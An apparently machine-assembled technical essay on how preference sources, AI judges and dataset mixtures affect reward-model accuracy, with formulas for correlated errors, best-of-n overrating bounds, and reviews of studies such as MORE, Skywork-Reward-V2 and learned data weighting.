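The effective number of sources is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

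$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{s^2}{v} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

Four sources are worth 1.6 independent ones when $\rho = 0.5$, and about 3.1 when $\rho = 0.1$. Adding more sources soon adds little, because the effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$, where the limit is 2, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98.

Clemen and Winkler described this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), finding that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can contribute "tend to be remarkably low". When the formula is applied to AI judges, a panel of ten is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges in Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and a panel of nine to about 2.2 in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

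Errors can also cancel completely. If one source overrates long answers by exactly as much as another underrates them, the average has no length bias. The length biases in Olmo 3's two kinds of judgement could not cancel, because both favoured longer answers.

The formula for the effective number assumes equally accurate sources. Suppose a good source has an error variance of 1, a poor one has a variance of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their plain average has an error variance of 1.75, which is higher than that of the good source alone, and the best weight for the poor source is zero. If the errors were uncorrelated, the best weight for the poor source would be 20%, which would lower the variance from 1 to 0.8.

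The average correlation also doesn't show which sources share errors. Three sources with identical errors and a fourth with independent errors have an average correlation of 0.5, so a plain average is again worth 1.6 sources. Giving the fourth source half of the total weight raises this to 2. If every pair of sources instead had a correlation of 0.5, changing the weights would not help. Hossain and colleagues found that errors concentrated in a few judges can lower the measured correlation even as majority votes become less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find such groups of judges.

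### How far the best of many answers is overrated

A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ answers also selects for error, because an overrated answer is more likely to win. Afrin and Shihab show that the average score overrates the winner by an expected amount of at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

provided that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$.

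The proof bounds the largest error among the $K$ candidates, which the winner's error can't exceed. If $z_k$ is the error of candidate $k$ and $\lambda$ is any positive number, then $e^{\lambda \max z_k}$ is at most the sum of the $K$ terms $e^{\lambda z_k}$. The expected value of that sum is at most $K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$, even if the candidates aren't independent. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ shows that the expected largest error is at most $\log K/\lambda + \lambda v/2$. This expression is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals the bound above.

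With $s^2 = 1$ and $K = 32$, the bound falls from about 2.6 for one source to 2.1 for four sources with $\rho = 0.5$, or 1.5 with $\rho = 0.1$. The actual overrating is usually smaller, since an answer can also score highest because it is good. If quality and errors are both normally distributed and independent across candidates, and quality has variance 1, error accounts for a fraction $v/(1+v)$ of the winner's expected score advantage over an average answer, and higher quality accounts for the rest.

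| Sources | $v$ | Bound on overrating | Expected overrating | Expected gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.000 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Four, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 1.62 |
| Unlimited, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.500 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| Four, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.325 | 1.50 | 0.58 | 1.80 |

Going from one source to four with $\rho = 0.5$ reduces the expected overrating by 31% but improves the chosen answer by only 11%. An experiment that measures only the gap between score and quality can therefore make several sources look more useful than they are.

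Because the bound depends on the logarithm of $K$, halving $v$ lets a developer square the number of candidates, from 32 to 1,024, without raising the bound. When $\rho = 0.5$, adding more sources cannot reduce $v$ by more than half.

The condition on large errors also matters. Suppose a score overrates one answer in a thousand by 30 points and is almost exact otherwise. Its error variance is only 0.9, so the formula would give a bound of 3.5 for the best of 1,000 answers. But 1,000 independent answers include at least one overrated answer 63% of the time, and the expected overrating is about 19 points.

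### Agreement can't reveal a shared error

A developer can't calculate $v$ from the scores alone. Suppose four reward models all give a concise answer 2 points and a rambling one 3. The rambling answer may really be one point better, or it may be one point worse, with all four reward models overrating it by two points. The scores are identical in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. If we take any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the possible answers, add it to the quality and subtract it from every source's error, all the scores and every measure of disagreement among the sources stay the same, but the shared error changes.

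Disagreement between sources reflects only their own errors, because subtracting the average score from each source's score removes both the quality and the shared error. Disagreement can therefore be badly misleading about the error of the average. In one panel of four sources, there is no shared error and each source's own error has a variance of 4. In a second panel of four, the shared error has a variance of 2 and each source's own error has a variance of 0.4. The expected spread of scores around their mean is 3 in the first panel and 0.3 in the second, but the error variance of the average score is 1 in the first and 2.1 in the second. Likewise, a filter that drops pairs on which annotators disagree, as HelpSteer3's does, can remove individual slips but not a mistake that all annotators make.

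Finding the error that sources share takes an outside measure of quality, such as a program that can check the answer, but errors in that measure can distort the estimate. Suppose four sources have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the developer checks them against a held-out judge whose independent error also has a variance of 1. Subtracting the judge's score from every source's score adds the same noise to all four apparent errors, so they seem to have a correlation of 0.5, and the four sources look equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. If the judge instead has the same bias as the sources, the subtraction removes the shared error that the developer was looking for.

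A second outside measure can correct for random noise. The developer calculates one set of apparent errors with each measure, then takes the covariances between the two sets. This removes the noise if the two measures' errors are independent of each other and of the sources' errors. Afrin and Shihab consider this independence most credible when the measures work differently, as an exact checker and a held-out judge do, and less credible for two closely related language models.

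### When the error model no longer fits

The model assumes that every answer has one true quality. If parents prefer a short explanation of why the sky is blue and physics teachers prefer a technical one, they differ because they want different things, not because either group has misjudged that quality. Averaging their preferences produces a compromise.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled judgements may be unable to reproduce them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fit finds the scores whose predicted choices come closest to the observed ones, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often. The result can therefore depend on how many comparisons each source contributes and which answers it compares. In a simulation with choices that no set of scores could reproduce, the predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points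 after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when a suitable set of scores existed.

Training also changes the distribution of errors, whereas in best-of-n an error that is rare among the policy's answers stays rare among the candidates. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches in which each new candidate depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and are no larger than before, given everything the search has already found. They state that the result doesn't cover training in which this condition can fail.

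Suppose every answer deserves a score of 0, but one source overrates a certain answer by three points. The original model writes that answer once in a thousand attempts. The highest-scoring of 32 samples is the overrated answer for only 3% of requests, whereas reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.3$ would, at its optimum, raise the answer's probability from 0.1% to 96%. If the developer averages this source with three others that score the answer correctly, the overrating falls to 0.75 points and the tuned policy writes the answer only 1.2% of the time. If all four sources share the error, the probability is 96% again. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, the policy writes the answer 64% of the time even though three of the four sources score it correctly.

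## What evidence would show that variety itself helps?

Suppose a developer tunes one policy on a single preference dataset and another on that dataset plus three more, and the second policy does better. Variety may have helped, either because the extra sources covered more kinds of answer or because the sources' errors cancelled out. But the second policy also learned from more pairs, and perhaps from better judgements or from requests closer to those in the test. An experiment can show that variety itself helps only if it holds these other factors constant.

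### Other reasons why a mixture can win

The most obvious alternative explanation for a gain from combining sources is the larger amount of data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models on 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o (the Tulu mixture), on 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets (the Skywork mixture), or on both. Training on both raised scores on their benchmark by 1.5 to 8.8 points over the better mixture alone, depending on the starting model. But training on only part of either mixture lowered the scores, so some of the gain may come from having 350,000 pairs. An experiment could control for this by fixing the total, for instance by comparing 80,000 pairs from one source with 40,000 from each of two.

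These scores also come from the best reward model for each combination of data and starting model, picked from runs with several training settings and random seeds. Picking the best run favours whichever recipe gets more attempts. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of two only about 0.6. Each recipe should therefore get the same number of runs, and the developer should choose settings using data that are not in the final test.

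A mixture can also do better because one of its sources gives better judgements. Having different sources label the same requests and answers can rule this out. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) has suitable data for reward models, with 155,577 comparisons by users of the chatbot site Arena and Gemini 3 Flash's judgements of the same pairs. Within each of its mixtures, such as 45,000 human judgements and 110,000 from Gemini, the two sources judge different pairs, so the total stays about the same. The number of judgements per pair also matters. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, independently, their majority is right 90% of the time, even if all three come from the same group.

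Relabelling the same pairs with several judges tests whether combining judges helps, but it removes any benefit from covering more kinds of answer. If the sources are datasets, the developer needs the opposite control, in which one judge relabels the pairs from every dataset. Any remaining advantage of the mixture then comes from its requests and answers.

It is harder to rule out that a mixture helps only because some of its data resembles the test. In Pukdee and colleagues' comparison of four datasets, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test requests also came from UltraFeedback. A mixture that included UltraFeedback would share this advantage. To avoid this problem, the test should use a source whose requests and judgements were both kept out of training. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) does part of this by treating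 eight public reward models as if they were people and testing predictions for ones left out of training. The tested model first adapts briefly to each left-out reward model, using 50 examples in one comparison, so the test measures how quickly it adapts to a new source, not how well it does without any data from that source.

Finally, the test judge may be related to a training judge. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 requests. Reward models, regardless of the mixture they were trained on, tended to rank answers from their own starting model or its close relatives higher than other reward models did. An independent evaluator should therefore come from a different model family and not have been trained on the training judges' decisions. Even then, it may share errors with them that only people or an exact checker would reveal.

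### What counts as a new task

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, distinguish four cases, depending on whether the requests are familiar or new and whether the models that write the answers are familiar or new. They trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback requests with answers from 17 language models. They tested these reward models on other answers to the same requests, on held-out requests, and on answers from four models outside the original 17. They used the ranking from ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the correct order of the answers.

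The table gives results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues report the last three as Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A tau of 0.705 means about 85% of pairs were in the right order.

| Requests | Models writing the answers | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 85% |
| New | Familiar | 85% |
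| Familiar | New | 80% |
| New | New | 79% |

This reward model performed no worse on new requests, but its performance fell by five or six points when new models wrote the answers. This matches the translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues, in which changing the summaries hurt performance more than changing the requests. Part of the drop may be because the four new models write answers that are closer in quality and so harder to rank.

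However, the "new" requests were a random sample from the same collection as the training requests, so the tasks were hardly new. A stricter test would leave out a whole kind of request, such as all legal questions. The judge was also the same in all four cases, because ArmoRM labelled both the training and test pairs. Testing each case with both a familiar and a new judge would give eight cases, and a claim about preferences in general needs evidence from the one where the kind of request, the answering model and the judge are all new. A tuned policy writes its own answers, so testing it always involves new answers, but the developer still has to choose new kinds of request and a new judge.

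### Why accuracy is not enough

Testing a reward model on preference pairs takes much less compute than tuning a policy against it, so many experiments include only the test. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well such tests predict the results of tuning. They trained ten reward models on versions of one dataset with different shares of the judgements reversed at random. Each model then served as the gold reward with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

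For each combination, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another directly against the gold reward, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that the proxy achieved:

$$\frac{\text{gain in gold reward when optimising the proxy}}{\text{gain in gold reward when optimising the gold reward itself}}.$$

If the gold reward rises by 1.5 points in the first case and by 2 in the second, the share is 75%. The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. More accurate proxies tended to produce better policies, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different ones. For mathematical requests alone, the correlation was 0.61 for best-of-n and only 0.15 for reinforcement learning. The link between accuracy and reinforcement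 learning results also weakened as the team reworded more of the requests used to measure accuracy.

Random reversals are probably a favourable case for accuracy because, unlike a bias towards long answers, they don't push the reward model in any particular direction.

Later results also show that benchmark scores are a better guide to how well a reward model works for best-of-n sampling than for reinforcement learning. *RM-Bench* (2024) finds that reward models with higher benchmark scores bring larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-n results across 113 reward models. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies after reinforcement learning.

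Malik and colleagues also tuned one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 of their reward models. Before tuning, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table leaves out three reward models with very low benchmark scores.

| Reward model's training data | Starting model | Reward models | Benchmark score | Tuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu and Skywork | Tulu | 3 | 64.8–68.7 | 59.8–60.4 |
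| Tulu only | Tulu | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Skywork only | Tulu | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tulu, with or without Skywork | Llama | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Tulu-based reward models trained on both mixtures all had higher benchmark scores than those trained on Tulu data alone, but the tuned policies averaged about 60 either way. The combination looks more than two points better than Skywork data alone. A likely reason is that the Tulu data was closer to the task, since the requests used for tuning came from the Tulu mixture. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but produced some of the worst policies.

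The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the reward models also differed in training settings and amount of training data. Two reward models trained on Tulu alone had the same listed settings, yet their policies differed by 0.8 points, so a one-point difference between single runs means little.

Reward models with similar accuracy can also give very different results when used for tuning. Hong and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with one trained under a penalty that keeps its scores centred on zero. The two were 85.0% and 85.4% accurate on familiar requests and answering models. When the team tuned a policy against each, the gold reward stopped rising halfway through training with the ordinary model but kept rising with the penalised one.

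### A decisive experiment

A convincing test would compare one, two, four and eight sources with a fixed number of pairs and evaluate the tuned policies themselves. The sources could be eight AI judges from different developers. All eight would judge the same 64,000 pairs in advance, but training would use only one judgement per pair. One judge would supply all 64,000 judgements, two would supply 32,000 each, four 16,000 each, and eight 8,000 each. Assigning pairs to judges at random would keep any judge from systematically getting easier requests.

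To keep the result from depending on which judges are in a mixture, the developer could train on judgements from each of the eight judges alone, eight different sets of two, eight different sets of four, and eight random divisions of the pairs among all the judges. If every judge appears equally often in the sets of each size, the average quality of the judgements is the same for every number of sources. Three random seeds for each version make 96 training runs. Another 24 runs, with each judge alone on only 8,000 pairs, would show the effect of data size.

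Each run trains a reward model and then tunes a policy against it, saving the policy at several KL divergences from its starting point, say 5, 10, 20 and 40. Comparing policies at equal divergences matters because one that has barely moved has had little chance to overfit. Comparing them at only one divergence could mislead, since using several preference sources might make no difference early in tuning but delay the later decline.

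Human annotators and AI judges from other model families would then compare the policies' answers with those of the starting model, without knowing which is which. The test requests should include kinds that are missing from the training data. Human judgements would be a major cost, because detecting the difference between win rates of 50% and 53% with 80% probability takes about 4,400 comparisons for each rate, and more if policies trained on the same number of sources differ from one another. The developer could limit this cost by running the human test at only one KL divergence, chosen before seeing any results.

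| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| With 64,000 pairs, scores from held-out judges and people rise with the number of sources, and the mixture of eight beats the best single source | Variety itself helps |
| The mixture beats the average single source but not the best one | Mixing protects against choosing a poor source |
| Eight sources beat one source with 8,000 pairs, but not one with 64,000 | The gain is only a data-size effect |
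| Held-out AI judges see a gain, but people don't | The AI judges probably share a taste |
| Reward models become more accurate, but policies don't improve | The benefit stops at the reward model |
| Scores stay flat or fall, and the margin of error rules out a useful gain | The claim is false for these sources and tasks |

The developer should identify the best single source on separate data, because the highest of eight test scores is partly due to luck. A result that shows no improvement but has a wide margin of error would be inconclusive. To confirm that variety helps, scores from held-out judges have to rise; a smaller gap between their scores and those from training judges isn't enough.

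This experiment would answer the question for AI judges only. The same design works when the sources are groups of people, but the developer should report each held-out group's score separately, because an average can hide a group that the policy serves badly.

### The closest published study

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, but they vary the models that write the answers, not the judges. They took the requests from a preference dataset for Olmo 2 and had pairs of models answer them again, always marking the larger model's answer as better. They then tuned six small open models with DPO. All six improved on average with the original dataset, which contains answers from many models and an AI judge's choices. With answers from one large and one small Qwen3 model, three of the six got worse, and the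 others improved much less or not at all.

The explanation they propose is a shortcut based on style. If the larger model uses a feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller in a share $p_r$, then guessing the preferred answer from that feature alone succeeds with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. More answers from the same two models repeat the pattern, but adding a second pair with the opposite habits would bring the success rate back to 50%. This works only if the habits balance within each subject. If bullet points mark the preferred answer in mathematics and the rejected one in law, they cancel out on average, but a policy can still learn a different shortcut for each subject. Adding models also won't remove a habit that larger models share,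 such as writing longer answers.

The comparison with the original dataset changes both the number of answering models and the method of judging. Curci and colleagues therefore also added more answering models while keeping the size rule, and this recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models they tuned. This is evidence that variety helps the tuned policies themselves when the requests are held constant. However, they chose the training settings by benchmark performance, so the policies did not necessarily move equally far from their starting points. The final scores also come from seven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following, not from held-out judges or people. The gain may therefore come from diluting quirks of style, and it does not show whether combining different views of what makes a good answer would help.

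## Does a reward model trained on several datasets judge unfamiliar tasks better?

Training a reward model on several datasets exposes it to more kinds of request than training it on one, but also to more standards for a good answer. What the model learns from one dataset can carry over to requests like those in another if their standards are compatible. If the standards conflict, the model has to learn which one applies to which request, or it ends up with a compromise that fits none of the datasets.

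### Five datasets tested on one another

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, used five public collections of human judgements to measure how well training on one dataset carries over to others. Helpful and Harmless are Anthropic datasets that Bai and colleagues collected. OASST1 comes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. WebGPT contains comparisons of answers a model wrote after searching the web, and Summarize contains comparisons of summaries.

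In an early version of the paper, the team cut each dataset to 17,106 pairs, the size of the smallest. They then trained a separate reward model on each, starting from Pythia, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The table shows how often each reward model matched the human choices in each test set. The untrained model matched them between 47% and 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

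| Trained on | Helpful | Harmless | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 66.8% | 35.9% | 62.9% | 60.1% | 53.3% |
| Harmless | 35.7% | 67.2% | 43.1% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| OASST1 | 59.1% | 43.3% | 66.6% | 66.3% | 55.8% |
| WebGPT | 61.0% | 41.1% | 64.0% | 67.4% | 49.1% |
| Summarize | 60.1% | 42.6% | 58.7% | 60.4% | 58.4% |

Excluding Harmless, training mostly carries over to unfamiliar datasets. The other four reward models average 65% on their own datasets and 59% on each other's, so they keep about three fifths of their lead over guessing. But the WebGPT model judges summaries no better than chance.

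The preferences in Harmless conflict with those in Helpful, as Bai and colleagues had already found. The reward model trained on Harmless agrees with only 35.7% of the choices in the Helpful test, fewer than random guessing would. Reversing its scores would give 64.3% accuracy, which is better than the reward models trained on OASST1, WebGPT or Summarize manage. The model has therefore learned something relevant to helpfulness, but it scores it the wrong way round. A likely reason is that a refusal often wins a comparison about harm and loses one about help.

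### Pooling, and who gets outvoted

When a developer pools the five datasets, the training loss is an average over all pairs, so each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

$$L = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,L_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of pairs in dataset $k$, $n$ is the total and $L_k$ is the average loss on that dataset. At full size, Summarize has 92,858 pairs, Helpful and Harmless have about 43,000 each, OASST1 has 18,165 and WebGPT has 17,106. Summaries would make up 43% of the pooled loss and WebGPT 8%, although nobody decided that summaries matter five times as much.

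Making the datasets equal in size removes this effect, but the other four still tend to reward the opposite of what Harmless rewards. The next table compares OASST1 alone, the best single dataset on average, with several ways of combining the five equal-sized datasets. MORE is the reweighting method that Zeng and colleagues propose.

| Training | Harmless | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
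| OASST1 only | 43.3% | 62.0% |
| Five separate reward models, scores averaged | 44.9% | 62.9% |
| All pairs pooled | 52.6% | 62.0% |
| One dataset after another, Harmless fourth | 53.7% | 62.4% |
| One dataset after another, Harmless last | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| MORE | 61.9% | 62.5% |

The pooled reward model was trained on five times as many pairs as the OASST1 model, yet the two are equally accurate outside Harmless. The pooled model is more accurate on Harmless, but its training data included Harmless pairs and the OASST1 model's did not. When the team averaged the scores of five separate reward models, the other four outweighed the Harmless model, and accuracy on Harmless stayed below 50%.

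The order of training mattered too. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Harmless did well when it came last because a model is less likely to forget recent examples. But Harmless reached 59.6% when it came first and 53.2% when it came third, so recency can't be the whole explanation. These are single runs, so differences of less than a point in the last column mean little.

### How MORE chooses its weights

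MORE recalculates the weights of the datasets at every training step. Each batch contains pairs from all of them. For each dataset, the method computes a gradient $g_k$, the direction in parameter space in which that dataset's loss rises fastest. It then looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible,

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \Big\|\sum_k \lambda_k g_k\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with } \lambda_k \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_k \lambda_k = 1,$$

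and updates the reward model using the loss with those weights.

For example, suppose a reward model has only two parameters, and its loss gradient is $(1, 4)$ on one dataset and $(1, -1)$ on another. The gradients have the same sign for the first parameter and opposite signs for the second. Equal weights give a combined gradient of $(1, 1.5)$, and a small step against it lowers the first dataset's loss but raises the second's. MORE sets the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, which cancels the second component and gives $(1, 0)$. A small step against this gradient lowers both losses.

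To save computation, MORE calculates these gradients only for the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. It also smooths them over recent batches. A step that would lower every loss if only this layer changed may still raise one of them, because the rest of the network changes too.

The rule also gives more weight to datasets with small gradients, whatever the cause. Early in training, when a reward model scores all answers about equally, a dataset with random labels has an average gradient close to zero, so the shortest combination would give almost all the weight to that useless dataset. MORE therefore suits a developer who already trusts every source and doesn't want to sacrifice any of them.

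### Larger reward models can hold both standards

A later version of the paper repeats the comparison with 40,000 pairs per dataset, a learning rate fifty times lower and four base models. To reach 40,000, the team had to repeat pairs from OASST1 and WebGPT, which gives those pairs more weight but adds no new judgements. The table gives the average accuracy over the five test sets. For the specialists, this average covers five separate reward models, each tested on its own dataset. The averages here are recalculated from the published scores for each dataset, because some of the printed averages don't match those scores.

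| Base model | Specialists | Pooled | MORE | Calibration error, pooled | Calibration error, MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 65.5% | 62.6% | 63.3% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 65.4% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 69.4% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

With the smallest base model, Helpful and Harmless conflict much less than before. In the early version, the pooled model scored 10 points lower than the specialists on Helpful and 15 points lower on Harmless. With the new settings, the gaps are 3 and 4.5 points. Much of the apparent conflict between preferences therefore came from how the team had trained the model, though the team changed the settings and added data at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

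With 7 or 13 billion parameters, one reward model trained on the pooled datasets does as well on average as five specialists, each tested on its own dataset. This makes sense if the Helpful and Harmless datasets apply different standards to different requests instead of disagreeing about the same answers. A large enough model can learn to prefer caution when someone asks for help with a burglary and detail when someone asks for help with a tax form. But if parents and physics teachers disagree about which of two explanations of the blue sky is better, extra parameters can't resolve the disagreement unless the model knows who is asking.

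Pooling the datasets helped most on WebGPT, the smallest, where it raised test accuracy from 67% to 72% with both Llama models. The specialists learned from a fifth as many pairs in total, so the gain could come from the amount of data as well as its variety.

MORE's lead over pooling disappears as the models grow, and with 13 billion parameters pooling is slightly ahead. MORE has a lower calibration error at every size, but that advantage shrinks too. Calibration matters for tuning because the tuned policy depends on the size of a reward gap as well as its direction. Suppose a reward model is 80% confident that answer A is better than answer B when it should be 70% confident. It then scores A 1.39 points higher than B instead of 0.85. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal tuned policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 16 instead of about 5.

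In the pooled runs, all five datasets supplied pairs for both training and testing. The results therefore show that one reward model can serve several familiar sources, but not whether it can judge an unfamiliar one. The team could have measured this by training on four datasets and testing on the fifth, leaving out each dataset in turn. The closest evidence is in the first table, where each reward model was trained on only one dataset.

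### Forty collections, one standard

Five datasets are few by current standards. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe 40 million preference pairs that the company Skywork AI gathered from more than 40 public sources. They removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark request, and tested their reward models on seven benchmarks. These benchmarks are therefore closer to unfamiliar data than the test sets Zeng and colleagues used.

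The first reward model was trained on 80,000 selected pairs. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs from far more sources did not raise the average benchmark score above the first model's.

The team then built a pipeline to check the judgements. In its first stage, annotators examine a small set of pairs. They use search engines to check facts and AI assistants to run code, but make the final decision themselves. The pipeline tests a reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs against this human-checked set, then searches for new pairs similar to those the model got wrong. A group of AI judges labels the new pairs after seeing similar human-labelled examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

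The second stage, which involves no people, compares the original labels of the remaining pairs with the predictions of reward models from the first stage. AI judges decide many of the cases where they differ. Filtering left 26 million pairs in all. Accuracy rose steadily as the team added more of this data.

The table compares the resulting reward model with an earlier Skywork model. Both started from the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

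| Benchmark | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 62.5 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 66.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 80.0 |

The gain on the original RewardBench is small because the earlier model already scored 93.1. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those with higher RewardBench scores did not consistently do better on the other benchmarks. Testing on RewardBench alone would not have shown most of the difference between the two Skywork models.

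The new model is less likely than the earlier one to choose an incorrect answer because of its style. RM-Bench pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles, and its hardest condition gives the incorrect answer the more impressive style. In this condition, the earlier model chose correctly 49.3% of the time and the new one 86.5%. Many public datasets are likely to share a bias towards polished answers, so pooling them would not have removed it.

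#### Checking did more than counting

Several smaller experiments help to explain the improvement. The team started with a reward model trained on the first pairs, then added new pairs checked in different ways. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI judges similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using AI judges without examples.

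Human judgement helped more when annotators had guidance and tools. In another experiment, the gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to each request should contain. It reached 3.2 points when they could also follow the full procedure with search engines and AI assistants. The team used a different set of pairs for each condition. Before the experiment, reward models trained on these sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise.

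The pipeline rejected 14 million pairs. Reversing the labels of those that contradicted the human standard and adding them to the training data raised the average over the seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The requests and answers in these pairs were useful, but their original labels were wrong, at least by the standard of the benchmarks.

The pipeline thus keeps the variety of the requests and answers but removes much of the variety in the judgements. It keeps a label from any of the 40 sources only if the label fits the standard that the annotators and AI judges apply, and otherwise drops or reverses it. It would therefore treat a source with an unusual but legitimate preference much as it treats a source full of mistakes. A developer would want a single standard for questions with a correct answer, and the team's AI judges classified about 75% of the pairs as objective and only 6% as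 highly controversial. This makes a single standard less of a problem here than it would be in a collection about taste or politics.

The requests vary less than the number of sources suggests. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of the data. By a simple measure of spread, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, the twelve task categories are as varied as 3.4 equally common ones. More than 95% of the pairs are in English.

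Liu and colleagues report that their data outperforms every existing preference mixture they compared it with. A model trained on only 290,000 of the early version's 16 million pairs beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, in average score across six benchmarks. The quality of the judgements evidently mattered more here than the number of pairs. The experiments don't show how much the variety of sources contributed, because the team never compared checked pairs from one source with the same number of equally well-checked pairs from 40.

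### Learning how much each pair should count

Checking millions of pairs against one standard is expensive, and the standard may not suit every purpose. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* describes a cheaper way to adapt mixed data to a purpose. The developer supplies a few thousand trusted judgements, called the target set, and the method learns a weight for every training pair.

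All pairs start with a weight of one. The reward model trains for part of the full run, typically a tenth, and the method then measures its loss on the target set and calculates how that loss would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more. Pairs that would have lowered the loss gain weight, and the others lose it, down to a minimum of zero. Training continues with the new weights, and once the run is complete, a fresh reward model starts with the weights learned so far. This usually repeats about ten times.

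For a single training step with learning rate $\eta$, the calculation is short. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on pair $i$ and $g_{\text{target}}$ the gradient on the target set after the step, the effect of the pair's weight $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\; g_{\text{target}}\cdot g_i.$$

A pair gains weight if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target set's gradient. In the earlier example with gradients $(1, 4)$ and $(1, -1)$, suppose the target set has the gradient $(1, 2)$. Their dot products with it are 9 and −1, so the first dataset gains weight and the second loses it. MORE gave the first dataset the smaller weight because it doesn't take into account which dataset the developer cares about.

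The formula leaves out how a pair seen early changes what the reward model learns from later pairs. The full method therefore differentiates through hundreds of parameter updates in some cases, and does clearly better than a version that differentiates through only one.

#### From chatbot votes to science questions

The reward model had 0.5 billion parameters and was trained mainly on 155,577 votes from the chatbot site Arena. In the hardest test, the target set contained 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and code, and the test set contained another 6,796 similar pairs. The judgements came from specialists or exact solutions, so both the tasks and the standard differed from those of ordinary Arena votes.

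Without learned weights, the reward model's loss on the test pairs was 0.663. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$, so the reward model had learned very little about these judgements from more than 150,000 votes. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. This raised the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct answer from 51.5% to 57.3%, which is a clear improvement, but the reward model was still weak.

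However, the method had used thousands of labelled examples of the task, so the task was no longer unfamiliar. A developer with those examples could also train on them directly. The team compared the two uses by adding science and coding pairs to 33,000 Arena votes. At every budget, the best result came from doing both, with only 250 of the new pairs reserved as a target set and the rest added to the training data.

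Weighting also worked better than keeping only the most useful pairs. On the same science and coding test, its loss was 0.578, against 0.619 for the best of three selection methods. When a selection method called TracIn kept only the 10% of votes it rated highest, the loss was 1.74, far worse than giving every answer the same score. Of those votes, 81% favoured the shorter answer, compared with 40% in the full data. This skew may explain the high loss, though the team did not test whether it did.

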